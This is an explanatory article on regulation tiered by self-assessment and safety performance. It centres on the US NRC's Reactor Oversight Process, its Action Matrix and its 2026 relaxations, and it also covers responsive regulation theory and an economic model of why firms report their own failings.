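# Tiered regulatory oversight based on self-assessment and safety performance

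## What is oversight tiered by self-assessment and performance?

Oversight tiered by self-assessment and performance is a way of regulating hazardous industries in which the firm does most of the checking and the regulator adjusts its effort to the firm's safety record. The firm looks for its own faults, records them, repairs them and reports certain results. The regulator inspects a sample of the work to check that the reports are accurate, and compares the results with thresholds it published beforehand. A firm that stays within the thresholds continues to fix its own problems. If it crosses one, the regulator takes a stated action, which may be extra inspection, a meeting with senior officials or, ultimately, an order to stop operating.

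The most developed example is the Reactor Oversight Process, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used since 2000 to inspect and rate operating nuclear power plants. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter that governs the ratings, says that plant operators whose safety performance stays within a certain band deal with their own problems and receive only the standard inspections. The NRC normally does more only when results exceed a threshold, and a table called the Action Matrix sets out which results lead to which response.

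### The working parts

A bus company can illustrate the terms. It is a licensee, a firm that may operate only with a regulator's permission, which the regulator can restrict or withdraw. Its mechanics test the brakes every week, log the readings and replace parts that fail. This is self-assessment, a firm's own structured check of its safety, with results that it records and acts on. Each quarter the company reports its breakdowns per 100,000 miles. This is a performance indicator, a number that a firm computes by a fixed rule and reports at set intervals for comparison with a published threshold. An inspector visits the depot once a year regardless of the company's record, which is called a baseline inspection. If breakdowns exceed the threshold, the inspector returns for a closer look, called a supplemental inspection.

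Crashes are a lagging indicator for this company because their number rises only after safety has worsened. Overdue brake repairs are a leading indicator because they pile up before anyone is hurt, but a regulator that counts only crashes won't learn about them until a crash happens.

The nuclear version has the same parts. Plants compile the indicators and send them every quarter to the NRC, which validates them, according to the NRC brochure *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016). The brochure describes baseline inspection as the minimum needed to ensure safety and security. That minimum is a policy choice and can change. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports a March 25, 2026 vote for a leaner framework that, together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%.

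### Tiers by hazard, by size and by performance

Regulators sort firms into tiers on several grounds, which people often confuse. One is hazard, meaning the harm a product or process could cause if it went wrong. For example, *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a US workplace-safety rule that requires firms holding more than a specified quantity of certain dangerous chemicals to analyse how an accident could happen and plan against it. The rule applies equally to two plants with the same quantities of the same chemicals, even if one has a spotless record and the other has had repeated fires.

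Oversight can also vary with plant size. The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in meat plants continuously, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visits fish processors about once a year. Coglianese and Lazer attribute this difference partly to size, since a permanent inspector is more economical in a large plant than in a small one.

Performance-based tiers, the only kind discussed here, depend on how well a firm has done. A firm can move up or down between them while its product and size stay the same. In practice, regulators may consider both performance and hazard. Every power reactor is a serious hazard, so NRC inspectors continuously monitor even the best-rated plants, and the lightest tier for reactors involves much more oversight than it would for a bakery.

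Performance-based tiers can be confused with performance-based regulation, which *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) defines as the state setting goals and letting firms decide how to meet them. For instance, the state might cap workers' exposure to a chemical without prescribing the ventilation. This is a way of writing rules, whereas performance-based tiers determine how closely a regulator watches each firm. A regulator can adopt either without the other.

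### Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

The idea that oversight should become stricter or lighter depending on a firm's behaviour owes most to Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). People had long disagreed about whether companies obey the law only under threat or can be persuaded to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that companies, and the individual managers inside them, have mixed motives. A firm that cares mainly about money will exploit a regulator who only persuades, while a manager who takes pride in doing the job properly will resent a regulator who only punishes, and may stop doing more than the law requires. Punishment also uses a lot of resources. They remarked that a mining inspectorate that favours prosecution will spend more time in court than in mines.

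They proposed a strategy called tit-for-tat, which the political scientist John Scholz had borrowed from game theory. Scholz modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do better cooperating than fighting. The regulator starts by cooperating, gets tough when the firm cheats, and relents as soon as the firm complies again. Against a firm that always cheats, the regulator loses only the first round. Firms that have cheated have a reason to reform, because the regulator will then cooperate with them again.

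A regulator that turns tough needs sanctions to use, and Ayres and Braithwaite introduced the enforcement pyramid to supply them. In their example, most of the regulator's activity is at the wide base, where inspectors try to persuade firms to comply. Above that come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and, at the narrow top, permanent revocation. The intermediate steps matter as much as the top because many agencies have had only one real power, such as taking a television station off the air. That power was too drastic to use for any but the most extraordinary offences, so firms had little to fear if they committed ordinary ones. Penalties that rise with each refusal also discourage stalling, whereas under flat penalties a firm may save money by putting off compliance and negotiating.

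The book's boldest claim is that a taller pyramid produces a gentler regulator, because firms that know how severe the regulator's response could become will settle matters at the base. The evidence for this is thin. A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a group that Ayres and Braithwaite called "benign big guns", which had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. This pattern fits the theory, but timid agencies that let firms off would produce it too. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that they could not tell from the data how well the agencies achieved their goals.

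Tiering by safety record also differs from the pyramid in *Responsive Regulation*. That pyramid responds chiefly to a firm's willingness to comply, although the book also describes moving up or down according to an industry's performance. A plant whose managers are honest and cooperative but run it poorly would stay near the base under tit-for-tat but move up under performance thresholds, because poor results trigger the response whatever the managers' attitude. Thresholds make the regulator more predictable but leave it less room for judgement. That is a real drawback if Braithwaite is right, in a later account also titled *Responsive Regulation*, that flexible listening matters more to the approach than the pyramid does.

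### Enforced self-regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, running from self-regulation at the base to detailed government rules with automatic punishment at the top. They placed enforced self-regulation one step above the base. Braithwaite had proposed it in 1982, in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, as a remedy for criminal law's failure to control corporations.

Each company writes safety rules for its own circumstances. The agency approves them or sends them back if they are too weak, and public interest groups may comment. The company then pays for its own inspection group, and government inspectors mainly audit whether that group is independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the group, the company's compliance director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, like breaking any other law.

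The argument for this is that insiders can see and do things that government inspectors can't. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a quality manager at a drug company who suspected that his laboratory staff, on finding a batch at 80% strength, would assume the test was faulty and record 100%. He slipped weak samples into the routine testing to see who reported them. A government inspector had no legal authority to do this. But Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish being able to find faults from wanting to. In their account, voluntary programmes stop violations that cost the company money or cost it nothing, along with some whose correction pays off later, and managers commonly ignore advice that asks for more. The compliance director's legal duty is meant to address this unwillingness.

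### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer took up the same subject a decade later, classifying rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the state intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or procedures, while a performance standard prescribes the outcome. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, usually, follow it.

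Coglianese and Lazer's most familiar case is food. Under HACCP (Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points), a meat plant charts its process from delivery to dispatch, lists what could contaminate the food at each stage, and picks the points where it can control the danger. For each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records its checks and what it did when a reading fell outside the limit. Coglianese and Lazer do not recommend this approach everywhere. They think the argument for it is strongest where firms differ too much for any one technology to suit them all and the government cannot easily measure the harm. Meat meets both conditions. The harm is hard to measure because inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, and perishable products may have to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive.

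Coglianese and Lazer also modelled when a firm will plan and when it will carry out the plan. Let *C* be the cost of planning, *M* the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, and *E(M)* the gain it expects before it starts. Left alone, a firm plans if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. The law needs a penalty for not planning if the first condition fails, and a penalty for not following through if the second fails. They expect both conditions to fail in most cases.

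In their numerical example, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing useful. *E(M)* is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a hazard the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million, *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000. The duty to fix any hazard it finds then gives the firm a reason not to look.

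### How these differ from detailed rules and from voluntary self-regulation

| Approach | Who decides the safety measures | Who does the routine checking | What brings the state in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | Government | Government inspectors | A breach of the government's rule |
| Voluntary self-regulation | The firm or its trade association | The firm | Nothing, short of a new law |
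| Enforced self-regulation | The firm, with government approval | The firm's own inspection group, which government audits | A breach of the firm's approved rule, or managers overruling the group |
| Management-based regulation | The firm, in a plan that meets set criteria | The firm, with government or private audits | A missing or inadequate plan, or failure to follow it |
| Oversight tiered by performance | The firm, within existing legal requirements | The firm, with baseline inspection | Results beyond a published threshold |

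Detailed rules are often criticised for becoming outdated. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a cycle in which firms exploit loopholes and the state writes ever more specific rules to close them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) find that specific rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They favour starting mostly with broad principles, provided that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply.

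These theories fit awkwardly with tiering by performance, because management-based regulation makes most sense where outcomes are hard to measure, while performance-based tiers need measured outcomes. The Reactor Oversight Process addresses this by combining numerical indicators with inspection findings, each of which the NRC grades by its importance to safety. The graded findings fill in where no good indicator exists, so the soundness of the tiers depends on the quality of the grading.

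### What the arrangement needs

The regulator depends first on honest reports. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only a firm's own experts could spot are often the easiest for it to hide. Inspection did little to offset this in the early years of HACCP for fish, because in about half of the FDA's annual visits the chosen product line was not running and inspectors had to rely on the firm's paperwork.

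The data must also be comparable across firms. Even with inspectors in every meat plant, the Department of Agriculture had no uniform criteria for deciding when a violation counted as a repeat. Coglianese and Lazer attribute this partly to the system's flexibility, since what counts as a violation depends on each plant's circumstances. Enforced self-regulation has the same weakness, because a firm that breaks its own strict rule may be safer than one that follows a lax rule.

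Thresholds need to be based on leading indicators and set low enough to leave time for repairs. Serious chemical accidents are rare enough that a plant could report none for years while its maintenance got steadily worse, so a limit on the number of accidents would give no warning.

Finally, the top sanction has to be credible. The NRC can escalate from milder measures to suspending or revoking a plant's licence. How well this threat works depends on whether the operator believes the commission would close a plant that a region relies on for electricity.

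## How does the US nuclear regulator decide when to step in?

The NRC grades problems at a reactor by colour, from Green for the least serious through White and Yellow to Red, and looks up the combination in a table called the Action Matrix. Anyone can see from the table which inspection comes next, which official will meet the plant's managers and what the plant has to do before oversight returns to normal. The agency adopted this approach in 2000, after years of complaints that its ratings depended too much on who made them.

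### Ratings before 2000

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, led to a recommendation that every nuclear plant undergo regular, intensive and open review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 12 to 24 months, staff from headquarters and the regional offices graded each plant in seven areas, which the agency later reduced to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024) describes what followed.

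In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators. Afterwards the NRC added a second process, in which senior managers met to review plants and decide which to put on a Watch List. A plant on the list usually faced a meeting with the five commissioners who head the agency and a shutdown of one to two years for repairs. The NRC estimated that this might have cost the owner $250 million to $500 million in dollars of the time. A third process gave each plant a shorter review twice a year.

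Many people outside the agency found the Watch List decisions subjective and hard to predict or repeat. Treatment varied widely between regions. Regional Administrators could override the senior managers, and the NRC concedes that the result did not always fit the plant's data. By the mid to late 1990s the public, the industry and Congress were complaining. Critics objected that regional offices attached different importance to similar problems, and that inspectors judged problems by their "regulatory significance", which was a poor guide to the chance of an accident.

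In March 1998, NRC staff proposed a replacement that would score every inspection finding, add up the scores in each area and compare the totals with thresholds. The Commission had doubts about the scoring, the leading role given to enforcement and the use of colours for performance ratings, although colours are now the best-known feature of the current system.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had meanwhile proposed objective indicators with thresholds that marked out three bands: one where the utility deals with its problems, one where the regulator responds, and one where performance is unacceptable. The NRC traces the five columns of the Action Matrix to these bands. So the idea of leaving well-run plants largely alone came from the firms that stood to gain from it. That is a good reason to look closely at where the thresholds lie and who has changed them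 since, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

Participants at a four-day public workshop in autumn 1998 broadly agreed on principles, and NRC staff sent the Commission a single plan in January 1999. The agency tested it for six months that year at two sites in each of its four regions. The panel that evaluated the trial included industry and state representatives and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) began at all operating plants on April 2, 2000.

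### Three areas and seven cornerstones

The designers started from the NRC's mission and asked which parts of a plant's performance matter to public safety. They identified three strategic performance areas and divided them into seven cornerstones. The NRC holds that satisfactory performance in all seven gives reasonable assurance that a plant is operating safely.

| Strategic performance area | Cornerstone | What the licensee has to do |
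|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | Keep upsets rare, such as a loss of off-site power |
| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Keep the equipment that controls an upset available and reliable, such as emergency power |
| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | Keep the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and the containment building sound |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | Be ready to carry out the plant's emergency plan |
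| Radiation safety | Public radiation safety | Limit the public's exposure from routine operation |
| Radiation safety | Occupational radiation safety | Limit workers' exposure |
| Safeguards | Security | Protect against sabotage and the theft or loss of radioactive material |

The four reactor safety cornerstones follow the stages of an accident: something disrupts the plant, the equipment meant to control the disruption fails, the barriers around the fuel fail, and the emergency plan becomes the last protection for people nearby. A weakness at one stage is less dangerous while the others are sound, but several weaknesses at the same stage can leave a plant relying on the other stages.

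After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC began withholding security details that could help an attacker, and from 2005 it rated security separately from everything else. Its staff later recognised that separate ratings could limit the agency's response and keep it from judging a plant as a whole. The NRC returned security to the common Action Matrix in July 2012. In its public letters, it still discloses only that a plant has one or more security problems above Green, without giving the number or colour.

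### Indicators and findings

The matrix combines inspectors' findings with the quarterly indicators, which licensees submit about 21 days after the quarter ends. One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns. The designers intended a White indicator and a White finding to represent the same level of safety concern, so that either would lead to the same response.

The two measure different things, however. An indicator is usually a count of events. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2017), which sets out the reasoning behind the matrix, gives the example of radiation doses to workers. A dose just over the limit and a grossly excessive one would each add one to the count, but inspectors can grade the excessive dose as a finding in its own right, and that grade will reflect its severity.

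Sometimes one failure pushes an indicator over its threshold and also produces a finding. To avoid responding twice to one cause, NRC staff recalculate the indicator without that failure. If it is still over the threshold, both count. If not, staff use whichever combination puts the plant in the more serious column.

Inspectors begin with an observation that might affect safety or security and needs a closer look. Before they can grade the problem, they have to establish that it is a performance deficiency. According to *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the problem must result from the licensee's failure to meet a requirement or standard, and the licensee must reasonably have been able to foresee and correct the cause. If a valve fails because of a manufacturing defect that nobody could have detected,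 the failure is not a performance deficiency, however dangerous it was, though it might still count towards an indicator.

### How the NRC grades a finding

The NRC grades findings through its Significance Determination Process. For the first three cornerstones (initiating events, mitigating systems and barrier integrity), it relies mainly on a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often different combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. Analysts estimate how much a deficiency increased the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

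Each threshold on the scale is ten times the one below it. In May 2026 the NRC adopted milder descriptions of White and Yellow to match a change in its enforcement policy.

| Grade | Added core damage frequency per year | Description in the October 2024 manual | Description since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate | Low |
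| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High | High |

Suppose a broken backup pump raises a plant's core damage frequency by 3 in 100,000 per year while it is out of service. If the pump was broken for a fifth of the year, the fault added 6 in 1,000,000 over the year and the finding is White. If it was broken all year, the fault added the full 3 in 100,000 and the finding is Yellow. The grade therefore depends on both how serious a fault was and how long it lasted. When a standby pump fails a test, nobody may know exactly when it stopped working, so the analyst has to assume a date, and that assumption can change the colour of a finding near a boundary.

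This calculation makes no sense for some problems, such as a worker's overexposure or a badly run emergency drill. The NRC grades those against set criteria, and it has a qualitative method for cases that don't suit a calculation. All seven cornerstones use the same colours, but a White in emergency preparedness rests on a different kind of evidence from a White in mitigating systems.

The NRC handles some violations separately, through what it calls traditional enforcement, because their effect on risk doesn't capture what is wrong with them. These include violations that are wilful, obstruct the NRC's oversight or have actual safety consequences. They don't determine a plant's column, although they can influence which of the available actions the agency chooses within it. If an ordinary performance deficiency underlies the violation, that deficiency still receives a colour.

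The NRC backdates findings because grading them can take months. A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the licensee, and it continues to count during an appeal. In an NRC example, a Column 3 plant clears its one Yellow finding in the middle of the first quarter. Inspectors raise a new problem in March, and the NRC grades it Yellow late in the second quarter. The new finding counts from January 1, when the first was still open. Two Yellows put a plant in Column 4, so the plant moves there retroactively, even though it had already cleared the first.

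### The five columns

NRC staff monitor the inputs continuously and formally review each plant every quarter. If a new input crosses a threshold, the regional office writes to the licensee. The table shows the columns in effect since the NRC reissued its manual in May 2026. The numbers 95001, 95002 and 95003 refer to inspection procedures of increasing scope.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection | Who meets the licensee |
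|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All inputs Green, apart from any White findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline only | No special meeting |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any other White inputs | Baseline and 95001 | A branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow | Baseline and 95002 | The Regional Administrator |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Baseline and 95003 | The Executive Director for Operations, and the Commission |
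| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC's judgement that it can no longer rely on the licensee | A separate process for plants in shutdown | The Executive Director for Operations, and the Commission |

In Column 1, the licensee uses its corrective action program to record problems, find their causes and check the repairs. Inspectors sample this work as part of the baseline program. A plant can stay in Column 1 even if they find many Green problems.

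A licensee whose plant is in **Column 2** must find and correct the cause of each White input. If several inputs fall in the same cornerstone, the NRC also expects the licensee to look for a common cause. Inspectors using procedure 95001 then review the licensee's analysis and judge whether the repairs will prevent a recurrence. In 2017 the NRC justified this light response by saying that one or two White inputs suggest isolated problems. The follow-up discussion can be as informal as a conference call with the branch chief, the regional manager responsible for the plant. If a security problem put the plant in this column, the NRC also notifies the state governor.

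In **Column 3**, the licensee must also consider whether its safety culture contributed to the problem, meaning the priority that its managers and staff give to safety over competing goals. Under procedure 95002, inspectors independently look for the same fault elsewhere in the plant, which the NRC calls the extent of condition, because a licensee that has missed the real cause will probably have looked in too few places. If inspectors find a cultural problem that the licensee overlooked, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment. The assessors can come from the same company as long as they have no responsibility for the areas under review.

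The Regional Administrator then normally discusses the results with the licensee in public. If the plant is still in Column 3 after three years, the Commission may invite the plant's managers to explain why.

**Column 4.** The NRC expects the licensee to commission a safety culture assessment from a third party outside the company. It also expects senior managers to appear before the Commission within six months, although the Commission can set a later date. In the 95003 inspection, NRC inspectors examine how widespread and how deep the problems are. They also assess the plant's safety culture themselves, but may use the third party's results if they have first checked its methods and work.

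After the inspection, the regional office issues a confirmatory action letter. The letter records the commitments in the licensee's improvement plan and lists the actions that will allow the plant to leave Column 4 once the NRC has verified them. It is the only mandatory regulatory action in this column. The NRC must consider stronger measures, from a demand for information to an order to shut down, but need not take any of them. A plant with a Red finding can therefore keep running while it makes repairs. For that reason, the NRC advises its regions to consider inspecting a few key areas before the licensee has finished its own analysis, to help decide whether continued operation is acceptable.

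A plant enters **Column 5** when the NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect public health and safety. No combination of colours puts a plant there automatically. The agency's examples include repeated serious violations, a loss of confidence that the licensee is running the plant according to its design, and managers who repeatedly fail to stop old problems from returning. The NRC generally expects a plant to have been through Column 4 and a 95003 inspection first, but doesn't require it.

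The NRC then issues a shutdown order. The licensee needs a third-party safety culture assessment here as well, and its senior managers must discuss with the Commission what they have to fix before the plant restarts. Oversight passes to a separate process for plants in shutdown, with its own panel and a checklist for restart. If an owner voluntarily shuts down a plant because of poor performance, the plant can enter the same process without the NRC declaring its performance unacceptable.

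The matrix is thus most predictable for its milder responses. An operator can work out exactly what a Yellow finding will bring, but senior officials use their judgment to decide whether a plant must close, as they did under the Watch List. Some discretion is hard to avoid, since a formula for closure would have to anticipate every way an operator can lose control of its plant. This discretion also gives officials room to hesitate when closure would be expensive.

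### How a plant gets out

A plant that has entered a higher column stays there until it satisfies every objective of that column's supplemental inspection, even if the problems that put it there are gone. If it fails, the inputs stay open and the inspectors come back.

Some indicators improve simply because old events drop out of the count. If an indicator returns to Green before the inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the original colour, which keeps the plant in its column until inspectors are satisfied.

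Leaving Column 4 takes longer. The licensee must complete the actions in the confirmatory action letter, even if it has no open inputs. The NRC also looks for evidence of sustained improvement, which it says typically takes longer than several quarters. For up to two years afterwards, it may continue some of the closer oversight, including up to 200 hours of extra inspection.

Leaving the lower columns became easier in 2023. Until then, a finding normally counted for at least four quarters, even if the licensee dealt with it sooner. The NRC explained in 2017 that some inspections happen only once a year, so a result should stand until the next one. It also said that keeping findings open let them accumulate, which could reveal a broader decline that no single finding would show. Now a finding stops counting once the licensee passes the supplemental inspection. This rewards prompt repairs,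 but it also makes successive problems less likely to be open at the same time.

### Three White inputs, before and after 2026

The NRC weakened the effect of accumulation much further in 2026. Suppose a reactor has three problems in the mitigating systems cornerstone. In January, inspectors discover that a backup diesel generator could not have started for several weeks. In February, they find a badly maintained cooling pump. In April, the licensee reports that an indicator of equipment failures has turned White for unrelated reasons. The NRC grades both inspection findings White, and all three White inputs are open at once.

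Under the October 2024 manual, this reactor goes to Column 3. A degraded cornerstone was enough to put a reactor there, and the NRC then defined this as a cornerstone with one Yellow input or at least three White inputs at the same time. Three White inputs spread across one strategic performance area had the same effect. A reactor could move to Column 4 if, for example, two cornerstones were degraded at once, or one stayed degraded for more than five quarters while the plant had at least four White inputs open.

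On January 26, 2026, the Commission decided that multiple White inputs would no longer move a reactor from Column 2 to Column 3 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), dated May 14, replaced the October 2024 manual with one containing the revised entry rules. The change is in force, so the same reactor now stays in Column 2.

| What happens after three Whites in one cornerstone | October 2024 manual | May 2026 manual |
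|---|---|---|
| Column | 3 | 2 |
| Supplemental inspection | 95002 | 95001 |
| Licensee looks for a common cause | Yes | Yes |
| Licensee examines its safety culture | Yes | Not automatically |
| NRC checks independently how far the problems extend | Yes | Not automatically |
| Follow-up meeting | Normally public, with the Regional Administrator | With a branch chief or division director, possibly by telephone |

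The new rule does not limit the number of Whites a plant can have and stay in Column 2. Under the old manual, six Whites, three in each of two cornerstones, would have put a plant in Column 4, with a third-party assessment and an appearance before the Commission. The same six now put it in Column 2. The title of Column 4 still refers to a "multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone", but the manual no longer defines either term.

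This was the second time the NRC had relaxed the rule. At first, two Whites in one cornerstone counted as much as a Yellow, but nobody had documented a technical basis for that. The staff produced one in 2015, using a risk model and past supplemental inspection reports, and concluded that three Whites were closer to one Yellow. The Commission raised the number to three that December.

Any fixed number of White faults is an awkward threshold, because the faults can add different amounts of risk. If a plant has three faults that each add 2 in 1,000,000 to the yearly core damage frequency, the total is roughly 6 in 1,000,000, which is still within the White band. A rule of three treats this plant too severely. If each fault adds 8 in 1,000,000, the total is roughly 24 in 1,000,000, and a single fault of that size would be Yellow. The 2026 rule treats a plant in this position too leniently, and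 simple addition may even understate its risk, because faults that are present together can make each other worse.

The NRC could instead add up the risk from individual findings, at least those with a core damage estimate. It has been wary of this from the start. According to the NRC, the Commission told its staff in June 1999 to stop studying whether they could design a system to analyse the combined risk of numerous lesser problems.

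The disagreement is about whether the NRC can learn anything from several Whites together that it can't learn from each one separately. If the diesel generator, the pump and the failures behind the indicator have nothing in common, a larger inspection will probably find little that three small ones would miss. But three faults in the same group of safety equipment may well share a cause, such as an understaffed maintenance department. The NRC took this possibility more seriously in 2017, when it described three Whites in a cornerstone as "a more substantial degradation focused on a particular aspect of licensee performance".

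Under the present rules, the licensee is mainly responsible for finding any such common cause. The NRC still expects and reviews this analysis, and can widen the inspection if the licensee doesn't do the work, but inspectors no longer have to investigate for themselves how far the problems extend. A licensee that examines itself well loses nothing from this change, but the old rule mattered more for a licensee whose poor analysis may be part of the reason it has three Whites.

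### Patterns among minor findings

Green findings never add up to a White finding, but the NRC looks for patterns among them. It sorts findings by three cross-cutting areas that can affect any cornerstone: human performance, the licensee's ability to find and fix problems, and whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns. The NRC regards weaknesses in these areas as the usual root causes of poor performance.

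Twice a year, the regional office counts the findings from the past 12 months. Twenty findings in human performance, or twelve in finding and fixing problems, make a cross-cutting theme. If the same theme appears in three consecutive assessments, it becomes a cross-cutting issue. For employees' freedom to speak, one finding can be enough to make a theme if it affects more than one person. That theme normally becomes an issue at the fourth assessment, because such problems take longer to fix.

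The NRC relaxed this test in 2026 as well. Under the October 2024 manual, six findings that shared a narrower trait within either of the first two areas also counted as a theme. A plant with six findings that all came from staff not following procedures would have met that test, but it would now need twenty human performance findings of any kind. Safford recorded an instruction to reconsider the thresholds or find another objective test, so the numbers may change again.

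A cross-cutting issue doesn't move a plant to another column. The NRC can ask for a written response, a meeting or a safety culture assessment, and if the issue persists, the Regional Administrator may raise it with the company's board of directors. This lets the agency raise concerns early, but it relies largely on publicity and requests to put pressure on the company.

### Departing from the matrix

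The prescribed response will occasionally be wrong for the case. For example, a finding may get too much or too little attention because the grading process didn't anticipate that kind of finding. The NRC can then deviate from the matrix by doing more or less than the column prescribes. It can't use a deviation to change the column itself, so the public rating stays the same.

Only the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official, may approve a deviation. The regional office writes a memorandum describing the plant's problems, the prescribed response, its proposed alternative and the reasons for it. The Regional Administrator sends the memorandum to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, who must agree before it goes to the Executive Director. The Executive Director informs the Commission of every approval, and the NRC publishes the memorandum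 after notifying the licensee. Regional Administrators could once override the senior managers' decisions about the Watch List, but they can now only request a deviation and must defend the request in public.

The NRC can adjust its response in several ways that don't count as deviations and need no such approval. The regional office can widen a supplemental inspection if the licensee isn't doing what its column requires, and it can keep a closer watch on a plant that has recently left Column 4. A division director can also exclude certain old design faults that a licensee found through a voluntary review, if headquarters staff agree. But the NRC does deviate if it decides not to assess safety culture at a Column 4 plant itself and has no validated third-party assessment to use instead.

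The Commission has wanted deviations to be rare since the ROP began, and in May 2000 it told the staff to keep them to a minimum and explain each one to everyone concerned. After each deviation, the staff must work out why it was necessary and whether the rules should change. At a yearly meeting, senior managers review the approved deviations and the agency's handling of the plants with the most serious problems. In 1999 the Commission asked for a briefing every year, even if no plant needed action from the agency's leadership. Under the 2026 revision, it holds a separate meeting on the results only when a plant's performance is poor enough to meet set criteria.

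## Why would a firm report its own failings?

A nuclear plant that records a serious fault gives the NRC evidence that may count against the plant. Until May 2026, a fault that the NRC graded White normally moved the plant to Column 2 of the Action Matrix, even if the plant's own engineers had found it. The plant then paid for an extra inspection and got a worse public rating. If the engineers had kept quiet or never looked, the plant would have stayed in Column 1 unless an inspector found the fault or the equipment failed.

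Any system of performance-based tiers gives firms a reason to hide their failings, and a more comfortable bottom tier strengthens that reason. Economists have modelled the problem by assuming that a firm cares only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite would call that a caricature of most firms, but a system that gets honest reports even from such a firm doesn't depend on its managers' goodwill.

### Why firms comply when fines are small

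Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) starts from a puzzle in US pollution control. Agencies inspected rarely and seldom fined the violators they caught, yet firms seemed to comply much of the time. Harrington showed that firms can still have reason to comply if an agency treats them according to their records, an approach economists call state-dependent enforcement. The agency puts firms in a lenient group or a strict one. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. It can return after an inspector finds it complying.

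Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 in each period. In the lenient group, the chance of inspection is 0.1 and there is no fine. In the strict group, the chance is 0.5 and the fine is 15. The firm counts a cost one period ahead as 0.9 of the same cost today. If it considered only the current period, it would never comply, because violating costs nothing in the lenient group and an expected 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 in the strict group, which is less than 10.

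The firm's choice also affects which group it will be in next. Let *L* be its total discounted cost from now on if it starts in the lenient group, and *S* the same total if it starts in the strict group. If it violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict group, then:

*L* = 0.9 × (0.1*S* + 0.9*L*)

*S* = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5*L* + 0.5*S*)

The solution is *L* = 14.06 and *S* = 29.69. We can check that the firm can't do better by changing its choice for one period and keeping the rest of the plan the same.

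| Where the firm is now | Total cost if it violates now | Total cost if it complies now |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient group | 14.06 | 10 + 0.9 × 14.06 = 22.66 |
| Strict group | 7.5 + 0.9 × 29.69 = 34.22 | 29.69 |

This plan is the firm's best option. In the strict group, complying costs 2.5 more than the expected fine, but it gives the firm a 50% chance of returning to the lenient group. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (29.69 − 14.06), or about 7. The regulator never collects a fine from this firm, because the firm breaks the rule only where the fine is zero.

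The leverage is limited, though. The firm spends an average of ten periods in the lenient group for every two in the strict group, so it complies a sixth of the time. More inspections in the lenient group would catch it sooner, but even with an inspection every period, it would still violate whenever it was in that group and comply two-thirds of the time overall. The strict group is a threat mainly because the firm will have to comply there, which is no threat to a firm that already complies in both groups. To get compliance in both groups through fines, the regulator would need a fine of 100 in the lenient group and 20 in the strict one, so that the expected fine equals the cost of compliance in each.

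A strict tier also burdens firms that comply, since it can bring inspection fees, demands on management time and bad publicity. If those burdens came to about 61 a period in this example, the firm would comply in the lenient group even if violations there carried no fine.

In the strict group, the firm would still comply if the fine fell from 15 to 6. It would stop complying if it counted next period's costs at less than about 42% of today's. A company close to bankruptcy or a plant manager who expects to leave soon might reason that way.

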